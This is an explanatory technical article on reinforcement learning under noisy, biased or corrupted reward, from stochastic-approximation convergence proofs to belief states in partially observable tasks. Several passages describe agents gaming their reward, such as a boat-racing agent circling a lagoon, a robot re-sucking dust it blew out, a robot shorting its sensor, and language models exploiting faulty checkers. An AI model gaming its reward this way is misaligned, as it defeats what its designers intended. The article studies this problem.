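# Reinforcement learning with noisy or unreliable feedback

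## What feedback means in reinforcement learning, and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Nobody shows the agent a correct action to copy, so it can judge its actions only by this number. Engineers have used this method to train game players, robot controllers and advertising systems, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes it as central to building language models that reason well.

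The reward may come from a sensor, a person who gives marks, a log of clicks, or a program that compares an answer with a key. All of these sources produce errors. Some errors cancel out over many trials and do little more than slow the agent's learning. Others recur whenever the agent does a particular thing, and if they raise the reward, the agent can learn to do that thing more often.

### A robot in two rooms

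The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. For example, a robot might clean a flat with a kitchen and a hall. The *state* is the room the robot is in. Each minute, the robot chooses an *action*, either cleaning or moving to the other room, and receives a *reward* from 0 to 1 based on how much dirt it removed. The kitchen is dirtier, so an hour of cleaning there earns more reward.

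| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| kitchen | clean | kitchen | 0.6 |
| kitchen | cross | hall | 0 |
| hall | clean | hall | 0.3 |
| hall | cross | kitchen | 0 |

In general, each possible next state has a probability. If the door sticks one time in ten, crossing fails with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

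A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *value* of a policy in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it follows the policy. Over an endless run that total could be infinite, so theorists usually apply *discounting*, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, cleaning the kitchen for ever is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, and cleaning the hall for ever is worth 3. A robot that starts in the hall should cross to the kitchen, because giving up one minute's reward and then getting the kitchen's 6, discounted once, is worth 5.4. With γ below 0.5 it should stay in the hall, because future rewards then count for too little to make up for the lost minute. A finite process with discounting always has at least one policy that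 is best from every state, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) recall in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

The robot starts without the table and has to learn by trying that the kitchen is better. *Regret* is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy in hindsight. Over 100 minutes, starting in the hall, a robot that follows the best policy crosses to the kitchen at once and collects 99 × 0.6 = 59.4. A robot that cleans the hall for 20 minutes before crossing collects 6 + 0 + 79 × 0.6 = 53.4, so its regret is 6.

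### True reward and observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of reward. The *true reward* scores behaviour as the designer intends, and the *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. The paper's example is a boat-racing game in which an agent found that it could circle in a small lagoon, hit the same targets repeatedly, and collect a high score while losing every race. The two rewards agree for most ways of playing the game, but circling in the lagoon earns a high observed reward and a low true reward.

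Whether feedback is wrong depends on what it was meant to measure. Often nobody can look up the true reward, and even defining it involves a choice. Suppose a language model reaches the correct answer to a mathematics problem through faulty steps. Full marks are right if the designer wants correct answers, but Gupta and Joshi note that they are a false positive (a reward for a wrong response) if the designer wants valid reasoning.

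The distinction also affects regret, which one can measure in either observed or true reward. Everitt and colleagues use true reward. An agent can have no regret in observed reward but a great deal in true reward, and the kinds of error below differ mainly in how large a gap they can create between the two.

### Kinds of error, from mild to severe

**Zero-mean noise.** Suppose the robot's dirt sensor readings scatter around the correct figure with a standard deviation of 0.3, as large as the whole difference between the rooms. A single reading is almost useless, but after 100 minutes of cleaning in each room, the error of each room's average is about 0.03, and the kitchen stands out clearly. This works because the error averages zero *given everything that happened before*, including where the robot is and what it has just done. A sensor that reads high in the bright kitchen and low in the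 dim hall might have an average error of zero over the whole flat, but it would still mislead the robot about which room to clean. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) gives temperature and lighting as ordinary causes of sensor noise, and either could produce harmless jitter or a bias that depends on the room.

**Class-conditional noise.** Now replace the sensor with a person who looks at a photograph after each minute and marks the patch clean (1) or not clean (0). A minute's work gets the patch clean 60% of the time in the kitchen and 30% of the time in the hall. The annotator is careless: 10% of dirty patches pass and 20% of clean ones fail, at random, whatever else the photograph shows. The error rate depends only on the true label, which is what "class-conditional" means. Gupta and Joshi give the resulting average:

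average observed reward = f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) × true reward,

where f₊ is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses accepted, and f₋ the false-negative rate, the share of right responses rejected. The factor in brackets is Youden's index J, here 0.7. The kitchen's average mark comes to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52 and the hall's to 0.31.

More photographs will not move 0.52 to 0.6, so this error is a bias. It is fairly mild, because the same linear function transforms every true reward and the kitchen stays ahead. Its lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, so the robot needs more samples to detect it. When J = 0 the marks carry no information, and when J is negative they rank the rooms in reverse order. Even when J is positive, the bias can cause a problem if the agent can decide how long a task lasts. The constant f₊ adds a little reward for every extra step, so the agent can earn more by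 prolonging the task.

Annotators can also make less random mistakes. One who assumes that any white tile is clean will mislabel the same dirty white tile every time the robot visits it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of language-model training, separates mistakes in the answer key from mistakes in the program that compares responses with the key. It describes the program's mistakes as often fixable, large-scale annotation errors as the persistent problem, and real-world noise as often systematic and ambiguous. A wrong entry in an answer key penalises the right answer every time that question comes up, so an error rate averaged over the whole data set does not show what happens on each question.

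**Adversarial changes within a budget.** Suppose next that somebody tampers with the log. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, have click fraud in mind. An advertising platform learns which advertisement to show from the clicks it records, and a competitor's bot triggers one advertisement over and over without clicking, so that it looks unpopular. Their setting is a *bandit* problem, a decision process with only one state, in which the options are known as arms. In every round chance draws a reward for each arm; the adversary sees the draws and may change them; then the learner's choice comes out of the probabilities it had already fixed, and it receives the altered reward for that arm. The corruption budget C caps the damage over the whole run:

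sum over rounds of (largest change to any arm's reward in that round) ≤ C.

If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, a budget of 50 lets the adversary reverse 50 of these values, whether the run lasts a thousand rounds or a million. The adversary can choose which rounds to change, and early changes usually do the most damage because common algorithms base most of their choices on a few observations at the start. Such changes can also happen without malice, as when a building site lowers the ratings of the restaurant next door for a month.

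Papers on this model differ in which rewards they use to measure regret. Lykouris and colleagues use the altered rewards, while *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) uses the rewards of the underlying environment, without the tampering. Under the definition above, tampering can shift the learner's total by at most C and the best arm's total by at most C, so the two regrets differ by at most 2C, and the choice matters little when the budget is small.

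**Systematic error.** The total error has no such cap when it comes from an action the agent can repeat. If the robot's dirt sensor is at the mouth of its suction pipe and the robot can blow its dustbin out over the floor, it can suck up the same dust again and again, for an observed reward of 0.9 a minute and a true reward of 0. By the earlier arithmetic, doing this forever has an observed value of 9, compared with 6 for cleaning the kitchen, so a robot that estimates both values perfectly will choose it. Over 100 minutes, it loses 60 units of true reward compared with a robot that cleans the kitchen throughout, but its regret in observed reward is zero. More data only makes the robot more certain of the wrong choice. The total error grows by 0.9 every minute, so no fixed budget C covers a long enough run.

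Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They reject the simplifying assumption that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount, because all their examples violate it. In those examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones where the observed reward is high and the true reward is little or nothing. Their formal model treats the error as a function of the state and leads to discouraging results about what an agent can learn.

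The effect of a systematic error also depends on its direction. If the sensor wrongly reads zero in one corner of the kitchen, the robot learns to avoid that corner and loses the reward available there. If the sensor wrongly reads high, the robot learns to stay there. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found this asymmetry when they trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Systematic false negatives acted much like random noise, whereas systematic false positives caused anything from a plateau below the achievable level to a collapse in performance. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. For example, a robot can't learn that blowing out its bin brings reward if it never does so during training.

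These four kinds of error are ordered by their structure, but the size of an error can reverse the order in a particular case. For example, an annotator with J below zero does more harm than a systematic error of 0.01 in a corner the robot rarely visits.

### Errors in the observed state

An agent can also receive an exact reward and be mistaken about where it earned it. Suppose the robot's location sensor reports the wrong room one minute in five, and the robot spends half its cleaning time in each room. The average reward it records for the kitchen is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and for the hall 0.36. More data bring the recorded averages closer to these values rather than to the true averages of 0.6 and 0.3, because the robot keeps recording some rewards under the wrong room.

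Sensor noise also creates a difficulty that reward noise does not, because the robot must act on its sensor readings and one reading may not be enough to act well. If the robot was in the kitchen a minute ago and has not moved to another room, it is probably still there, whatever the sensor shows now. A good policy therefore has to use the history, not just the latest reading. The usual model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent gets only incomplete information about the state.

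Discussions of noisy feedback sometimes confuse errors in the reward with errors in what the agent observes. Wang and colleagues list adversarial noise as a problem with reward functions, but the attack they cite alters the frames of a video game, which the agent uses to observe the state. The two problems need different remedies, because correcting the reward leaves the agent just as unsure what state it is in.

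### Three meanings of "noise-free"

Theoretical papers often open with a premise that sounds as if it excluded error altogether. It can mean any of three things.

The reward may be *deterministic*, meaning that the same action in the same state always brings the same number. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (2026) writes the received reward as a fixed function of state and action plus a noise term, and calls rewards deterministic when that term is always zero. Papers often assume deterministic rewards for convenience. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) does so to simplify notation, and says in a footnote that its results extend to random rewards. Other methods need the assumption. When Wang and colleagues estimate an unknown error rate from repeated observations, they require the true reward to be deterministic, because otherwise they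 could not tell from the data whether a reward varies by nature or is fixed but misreported.

Feedback may mean a reward function that is known in advance. In one of the basic algorithms that Chi and colleagues present, the reward function is an input, like the discount factor. The algorithm draws samples only to learn where each action leads, so it receives no reward signal that could be wrong. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) assume a deterministic, known reward and remark that extending their work to unknown random rewards "poses no real difficulty".

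It may instead mean that the observed reward is unbiased, or right on average. Individual rewards may be far off, but their mean, given the state, the action and everything that came before, is correct.

Most classical theorems require only that the reward be correct on average. The convergence proofs published between 1951 and 1994 allow random noise, under conditions on its spread and on the size of the learning steps. A policy's value is an expected sum of discounted rewards, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. An error with mean zero at every step therefore adds 0 + γ × 0 + γ² × 0 + … and leaves every policy's value unchanged. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) allows rewards to be random but writes them as a fixed function, because solving the problem mostly requires only their expectation.

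In these theorems, however, the correct reward is simply the mean of the rewards received. The proofs do not address whether that mean matches what the designer wanted, which depends on the sensor or the annotator. The dust-blowing robot's reward is deterministic, and the robot could even have the full reward function in advance, including the 0.9 for blowing out the bin. A learning algorithm with a convergence guarantee would still converge to a policy of blowing dust over the floor.

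## 1951 to 1994: convergence proofs that allow random noise in the reward

The convergence proofs of reinforcement learning descend from a problem in statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the setting at which an experiment's average response hits a target, when each run gives only a noisy response. In a bioassay, for example, an experimenter may look for the dose at which half of all subjects respond, while each test shows only whether one subject did. Their rule for choosing the next dose is

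xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ (target − yₙ),

where xₙ is the current dose, yₙ is 1 for a response and 0 for none, the target is 0.5, and aₙ is a step size. The dose goes down after a response and up otherwise. With equal steps it would keep jumping about for ever, so the steps shrink, for instance as 1/n.

The proof follows bₙ, the mean squared distance between xₙ and the right dose:

bₙ₊₁ = bₙ − 2aₙdₙ + aₙ²eₙ.

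Here dₙ, which is never negative, measures the average pull towards the right dose, and eₙ is the mean squared gap between response and target. Random error has mean zero, so it drops out of the middle term and enters only through the last one, where the step size is squared. If the squares aₙ² have a finite sum, the noise can add only a finite amount to the error in the dose over the whole run. The aₙ themselves must sum to infinity so that the remaining steps can always cover the distance to the right dose. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions.

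Estimating an average reward is a special case, with the update x ← x + a(r − x). Steps of a = 1/n give the ordinary average. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... shrink too fast, and half of the starting error remains because the product of the factors (1 − a) tends to 1/2. A constant step of 0.1 removes the starting error, but the estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation about 0.23 times that of a single reward.

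Robbins and Monro assumed that every response lies within fixed bounds. They thought a bound on the variance might be enough, but did not know whether their theorems would still hold.

### Q-learning as a contraction plus noise

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989, applies the same averaging to a decision process. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s,a) for each state and action: its estimate of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When it receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

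Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)],

where α is the step size and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. For the robot in two rooms with γ = 0.9, the correct entries are 6 for cleaning the kitchen, 4.86 for leaving it, 5.4 for crossing from the hall and 5.16 for cleaning the hall a minute longer before crossing.

The quantity in square brackets contains the agent's own estimates, so an error in one entry can spread to others. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, dealt with this by splitting the bracket into its mean and a remainder. Write R(s,a) for the mean reward and P(s′|s,a) for the probability of moving to s′. The mean is

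F(Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b), summed over s′,

and the remainder is

w = [r − R(s,a)] + γ [max_b Q(s′,b) − its mean over s′].

The update then becomes Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [F(Q)(s,a) − Q(s,a) + w], which has the form of Robbins and Monro's rule.

The function F is a *contraction*, meaning that if two tables differ by at most D in every entry, F turns them into tables that differ by at most γD. This is because the reward R appears in both results and cancels, and the largest entries of matching rows differ by at most D. Only one table stays the same under F, and it holds the correct values, usually written Q*.

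The remainder w combines randomness in the reward and in the next state. A convergence proof therefore has to handle noise even when the reward is exact, and a noisy sensor only adds to w. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, take the reward to be a fixed function of state and action. They assume this for convenience, since the averaging theorem they apply to the random transitions would also cover random rewards.

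### Why the noise dies out

Tsitsiklis proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 for any task with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, under these conditions:

- Given everything that happened before the current reward and next state, w has mean zero.
- Given the same history, the mean of w² is at most A + B × (largest estimate so far)², for some constants A and B. Rewards with finite variance satisfy this.
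- For each state and action, the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. An entry has step size zero whenever the agent does not update it, so the agent must keep trying every action in every state for ever.
- The choice of which entry to update may depend on the past, but not on noise that has yet to occur.

An overall mean of zero does not satisfy the first condition, as the sensor that reads high in the kitchen and low in the hall shows. Regehr and Ayoub's statement of the averaging theorem assumes too little, because it fixes only the overall mean of each observation. If a fair coin is tossed once, scored 0 or 1, and that score is repeated at every step, each observation has mean 1/2, but the running average converges to 0 or 1. Their proof still holds because every transition in it is a fresh draw.

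To see why the noise vanishes under Tsitsiklis's conditions, follow it apart from everything else. For one entry of the table, the accumulated noise W changes by W ← (1 − α)W + αw. Since w has mean zero given the history, it is uncorrelated with W, and the mean square obeys

E[W²] ← (1 − α)² E[W²] + α² E[w²].

If the noise w in each update satisfies E[w²] ≤ σ² and the steps are 1/n, then the averaged noise W satisfies E[W²] ≤ σ²/n after n updates. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.01 after 900 updates. A shrinking mean square does not by itself imply convergence with probability 1, which follows from the condition on the squared step sizes.

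The argument just given requires a fixed σ², but the noise w contains the agent's estimates, so its variance could grow if they grew. Tsitsiklis therefore first shows that the estimates stay bounded. He divides the noise by a ceiling on the estimates that rises only in jumps. The scaled noise has bounded variance, so its accumulated effect becomes small. From then on, the contraction keeps every estimate below the ceiling, which no longer rises.

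The rest of the proof repeats one step. Suppose that from some time on every entry is within D of its correct value. The means F(Q) are then within γD, and the accumulated noise eventually falls below any chosen fraction ε of γD. After long enough, every entry is within γ(1 + 2ε)D. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 the factor is 0.99, so each round takes 1% off the bound, and there is no limit to the number of rounds. (Taking the maximum over noisy estimates also pushes them upward on the way, an effect that fades with the noise.)

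The proof does not limit how long a round takes. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvari derived an asymptotic rate for the error. With γ = 0.9 and all state-action pairs visited equally often, that rate is only 1/t^0.1, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many steps.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved convergence in a quite different way in *Q-Learning*, two years before Tsitsiklis, using an imaginary card game. They write each step of the agent's experience on a card (the state, action, reward, next state and step size) and stack the cards in order. To play an action, the player searches down the deck for a card with the current state and that action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below. On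 tails, the player discards the card and looks further down. If the search reaches the bottom card, the player receives the agent's initial estimate and the game ends.

The Q-table after n steps holds exactly the best achievable values in this game with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transitions approach those of the real task. Watkins and Dayan justify this by remarking that "its raw data are unbiased". The algorithm learns about reward only from the cards, so if their average reward is wrong, it solves a task with that wrong reward.

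Watkins and Dayan allow random rewards but require a fixed bound on their size, which rules out normally distributed noise. Tsitsiklis requires only finite variance. So do Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, who published a similar proof at about the same time in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. Their proof requires the variance of the whole update to be at most C(1 + largest error)², so noise may grow with the errors in the table. They also apply it to TD(λ), an algorithm that predicts the value of a fixed policy. Tsitsiklis objects that Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly fixes the step sizes in advance, and so does not cover an agent that uses what it has learned to decide what to try next, as both later proofs do. None of the three proofs covers a reward whose error has infinite variance.

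### What a bias does to the limit

The observed reward may also contain a bias b(s,a), a fixed error for each state and action. If the remaining noise has mean zero, the mean observed reward is R + b, where R is the true reward. Replacing R with R + b in the definition of F leaves w with mean zero, and F is still a contraction with the same γ because b cancels wherever R did. All of Tsitsiklis's conditions still hold, so Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal values for R + b rather than for the true reward R.

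How much true reward the agent loses depends on b. Suppose the bias is nowhere larger than e in either direction. Each policy's value then shifts by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ).

Let π* be the policy with the highest true value V, and π̂ the policy with the highest observed value Ṽ. Then

V(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) − e/(1 − γ) ≥ Ṽ(π*) − e/(1 − γ) ≥ V(π*) − 2e/(1 − γ).

The first and last steps each use the shift once, and the middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the observed reward. The loss is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the loss is at most 1, while values can reach 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

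The loss can come close to this maximum. For example, two rooms might have true rewards of 0.60 and 0.51 a minute, with a sensor that reads 0.05 low in the better room and 0.05 high in the other. The robot observes 0.55 and 0.56, settles in the worse room, and loses 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. The same bias causes no loss with the kitchen and the hall, because a robot in the hall gets 5.4 by crossing and 3 by staying, and the bias would have to be at least 0.12 to close that gap of 2.4.

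Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove the one-policy version of this bound for tasks in which each action has a fixed outcome. Their agents practise in a learned simulation and get rewards from a second learned model, so the full bound has another term for errors in the simulated movements. The bound held in all 525 simulated configurations but was usually far too pessimistic. The actual shift in value was 1.5% of the bound at the median and 99.95% in the worst case.

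The bound holds only if e applies in every state, including states a good policy would never visit. For the robot that blows dust out of its own bin, e is 0.9 and the bound is 18. This is larger than the whole scale, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### Biases that leave the best policy unchanged

A large bias can also be harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the task never ends, or if all episodes have the same fixed length, adding a constant k to every reward raises every policy's value by the same amount. The careless annotator's random mistakes both scale the rewards and add a constant, so they don't change the ranking as long as J is positive.

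The constant can do harm when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose the robot earns 1 for returning to its dock, which ends the episode, and nothing for wandering. With k added to every step, docking at once is worth 1 + k, and wandering for ever is worth k / (1 − 0.9) = 10k. Once k exceeds 1/9, never docking is worth more. A negative constant can make an agent end the episode early, leaving useful work undone.

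A less obvious harmless bias is *potential-based shaping*. The designer picks any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). Every policy's value from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, whatever the policy does afterwards.

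If Φ is 2 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, crossing to the kitchen earns an extra 1.8, going back loses 2, and each minute spent in the kitchen reduces the reward by 0.2. Cleaning the kitchen forever is then worth (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 4, which is the old 6 minus 2. From the hall, crossing is still worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.4 and staying is still worth 3. The actual loss is zero, although the general bound would permit a loss of 40 for added rewards as large as 2.

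If the designer gives the robot the 1.8 reward for entering the kitchen but leaves out the penalties, the robot learns to go back and forth between the rooms without cleaning. This earns 1.8 every other minute, which is worth 1.8 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 9.5 from the hall, while crossing once and then cleaning is worth only 1.8 + 5.4 = 7.2.

The constant offset is shaping with a constant potential, Φ = −k/(1 − γ), which explains why it fails in episodes of varying length. When an episode ends, no later term cancels the last potential, so shaping is safe only if Φ is zero in every final state. A nonzero constant potential violates this condition.

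### Noise and bias in policy gradients

Many algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, runs the current policy (one run is called a rollout) and multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the discounted reward that followed. The result estimates the direction in which to change the policy's parameters.

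The simplest example is a robot that chooses one room, cleans it for a minute and stops. It chooses the kitchen with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is an adjustable parameter, and the hall otherwise. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for the kitchen and −p for the hall. The gradient estimate is this derivative times the reward, which is 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the hall. At p = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 after a kitchen run and −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 after a hall run, with a mean of 0.075. On average, θ rises and the robot chooses the kitchen more often.

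Zero-mean noise in the reward enters the estimate multiplied by 0.5 or −0.5. Its mean is zero either way, so the expected gradient stays at 0.075. The variance goes up, from 0.051 to 0.073 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the robot needs about 1.44 times as many rollouts for the same precision. For longer tasks, Timor and colleagues show that independent noise of variance σ² adds at most

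σ²HG² / (K(1 − γ)²)

to the variance of the estimate, where H is the number of steps in a rollout, K the number of rollouts, and G² the mean of the largest squared log-probability gradient in a rollout. Their theorem also equates the expected estimate with the exact gradient of discounted reward. As printed, the estimator lacks a factor γᵗ on the term for step t, so with γ below 1 the two generally differ even when the rewards are perfect. The finding about noise does not depend on that factor.

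Bias in the reward can change the expected gradient. If the sensor reads 0.4 too high in the hall, the mean estimate is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.025, and the robot drifts towards the wrong room. Timor and colleagues split the mean squared error of the estimate, measured against the true gradient, into a variance that falls as 1/K and a squared bias that does not depend on K. The estimate's bias is the gradient of the total reward bias the policy collects, so it depends on whether the policy can collect more reward bias by changing its behaviour. A constant offset in episodes of fixed length therefore contributes zero. It can still slow learning, because adding 1 to both rooms' rewards leaves the mean estimate at 0.075 but raises its variance about tenfold. Practitioners therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, before computing the gradient.

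Since noise only adds variance here, a designer can spend money on either cleaner labels or more rollouts. Timor and colleagues choose the label cost per rollout, c, that minimizes c × σ²(c), where σ²(c) is the noise variance of labels at that cost. A budget B pays for B/c rollouts, so their bound on the variance due to noise is proportional to this product.

The best choice depends on how fast the variance of the noise falls as the price per label, c, rises. If the variance falls as 1/cᵖ, the designer should buy the most accurate labels available when p is above 1 and the cheapest when p is below 1. Averaging labels from several independent annotators gives p = 1, because three annotators cost three times as much as one and cut the variance to a third, so by this measure the choice makes no difference. The cheapest labels are also best if some noise remains at any price. In another example,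 the variance falls linearly to zero at a finite price, and both the cheapest and the perfect labels do better than anything in between.

This calculation counts only the variance that label noise causes. Rollouts also differ from one another by chance, and using more of them reduces that variance too, which favours cheap labels more than the formula suggests. For example, the robot that chooses one room might have a budget of 1,000, with cheap labels that cost 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.3, and careful labels that cost 4 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The product c × σ² is 0.09 for the cheap labels and 0.04 for the careful ones, so the careful ones are better by the formula. However, the total variance of the gradient estimate is 0.073 / 1,000 with cheap labels and nearly three times as high, 0.053 / 250, with careful ones. The calculation also assumes that the budget pays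 only for labels. Where each rollout takes a robot an hour of work or a language model a long computation, the advantage shifts back towards fewer rollouts with better labels.

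## 1987 to 2022: learning when the state is observed through noise

The convergence proofs for Q-learning allow a noisy reward, but they require the agent to know which state it is in. Suppose the two-room robot, whose location sensor is right 80% of the time, keeps its table by sensor reading instead of by room. It reads "hall" and cleans. If everything up to then made the kitchen 95% likely, Bayes' rule now puts the chance of the kitchen at

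0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.83,

and the mean reward for cleaning is 0.55. If the earlier evidence pointed just as strongly to the hall, the mean is 0.30. Both cases update the same table entry. No single number is right for both, so the error no longer has mean zero given the history, which was the first of Tsitsiklis's conditions.

Q-learning can still converge in this situation. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan worked out the limit for an agent that explores with a fixed policy and tries every action. Each table entry converges as if its reading were a real state, with rewards and transitions averaged over the hidden states behind it, weighted by how often the agent is in each one when that reading appears. In the earlier example, the average of 0.54 that the robot recorded for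 the kitchen holds only if it splits its cleaning time equally between the rooms. If it spends 90% of that time in the hall, the average is 0.39. The way the agent explores therefore affects which values the table converges to, whereas with exactly observed states it affects only how fast the table converges.

### Belief states and the tiger problem

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as an ordinary decision process with a set of possible observations and a probability O(o|s′,a) of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent sees only the observations, but it can keep a *belief state* b, which gives each state s a probability b(s), and update it after every step:

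b′(s′) = O(o|s′,a) × Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / (probability of o), summed over s.

The belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future, so remembering more would not help the agent. The POMDP therefore becomes an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs, and the agent always knows its own belief. However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and computing them requires the correct probabilities P and O.

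Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent receives 10 for opening the door with the reward and −100 for opening the tiger's door. After either choice, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

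If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door brings 110p − 100 on average. With no information this is −45. After one signal from the left, p is 0.85 and the average is −6.5, still worse than paying 1 to listen again. After two agreeing signals,

p = 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97,

and opening the door brings 6.7 on average. A signal from the other side cancels one of these, so only the lead of one side over the other matters. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side has a lead of two. A lead of three would raise p to 0.995, but it takes 4.2 listens on average instead of 2.7, and the average reward per step falls from about 1.08 to 0.98.

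If each signal is right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent needs five more signals for one option than for the other before it chooses. An agent with noisier observations therefore needs more memory as well as more samples. An agent that reacts only to the latest signal can do no better than listen forever, with a reward of −1 per step.

### Policies without memory

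Singh and colleagues show that there is no limit to how much an agent can lose by acting only on its latest observation, even if it confuses only two states. In their example, two hidden states look identical. In the first, action A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while action B gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, the two actions swap roles. The values below are for R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

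| Policy | Value |
| --- | --- |
| sees the state and always picks the winning action | 10 |
| alternates A and B, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| picks A or B at random, half the time each | 0 |
| always picks the same action, which wins the first time | −8 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 2γR/(1 − γ), so it grows without limit as R grows. When states are observed exactly, some fixed rule from states to actions is always optimal, so randomness and memory can't improve on it. In this example, choosing actions by coin toss does better than any fixed rule, and remembering one's last action does better still.

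Methods such as Q-learning also estimate the value of an observation from the next reward and observation. Suppose two corridors lead to rooms that look the same, but only the first corridor's room contains a reward of 2. Singh and colleagues show that the simplest such method, TD(0), gives both corridors the same value, because each leads to the same observation with no immediate reward. Averaging all the rewards that follow each corridor would give them different values.

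These examples are worst cases. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, and that learning methods that rely less on the next observation often find good ones. But finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### Two kinds of hardness

Using the best policy with memory might avoid these losses, but computing it is hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that a computer can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem when the agent sees the state, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent does not. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE-complete problems are even less likely to have fast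 solutions than NP-complete ones.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. A plan for the tiger problem is a tree that starts with one action and branches to a further action after each possible signal. There are 3³ = 27 such trees for two steps, about 14 million for four, and 3³¹ for five. Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm keeps only the trees that are best for some belief. That leaves five of the 27, but it may keep more in other problems. Restricting the search to policies with a short description helps little. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, the problem is then complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP.

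*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that, for tasks with no final step, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. This holds even with discounting, although discounted values are easy to approximate in principle. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, all the rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the total value, so a finite search can find the best value to that accuracy. But no algorithm can determine in every case whether a value is just above the threshold or exactly on it.

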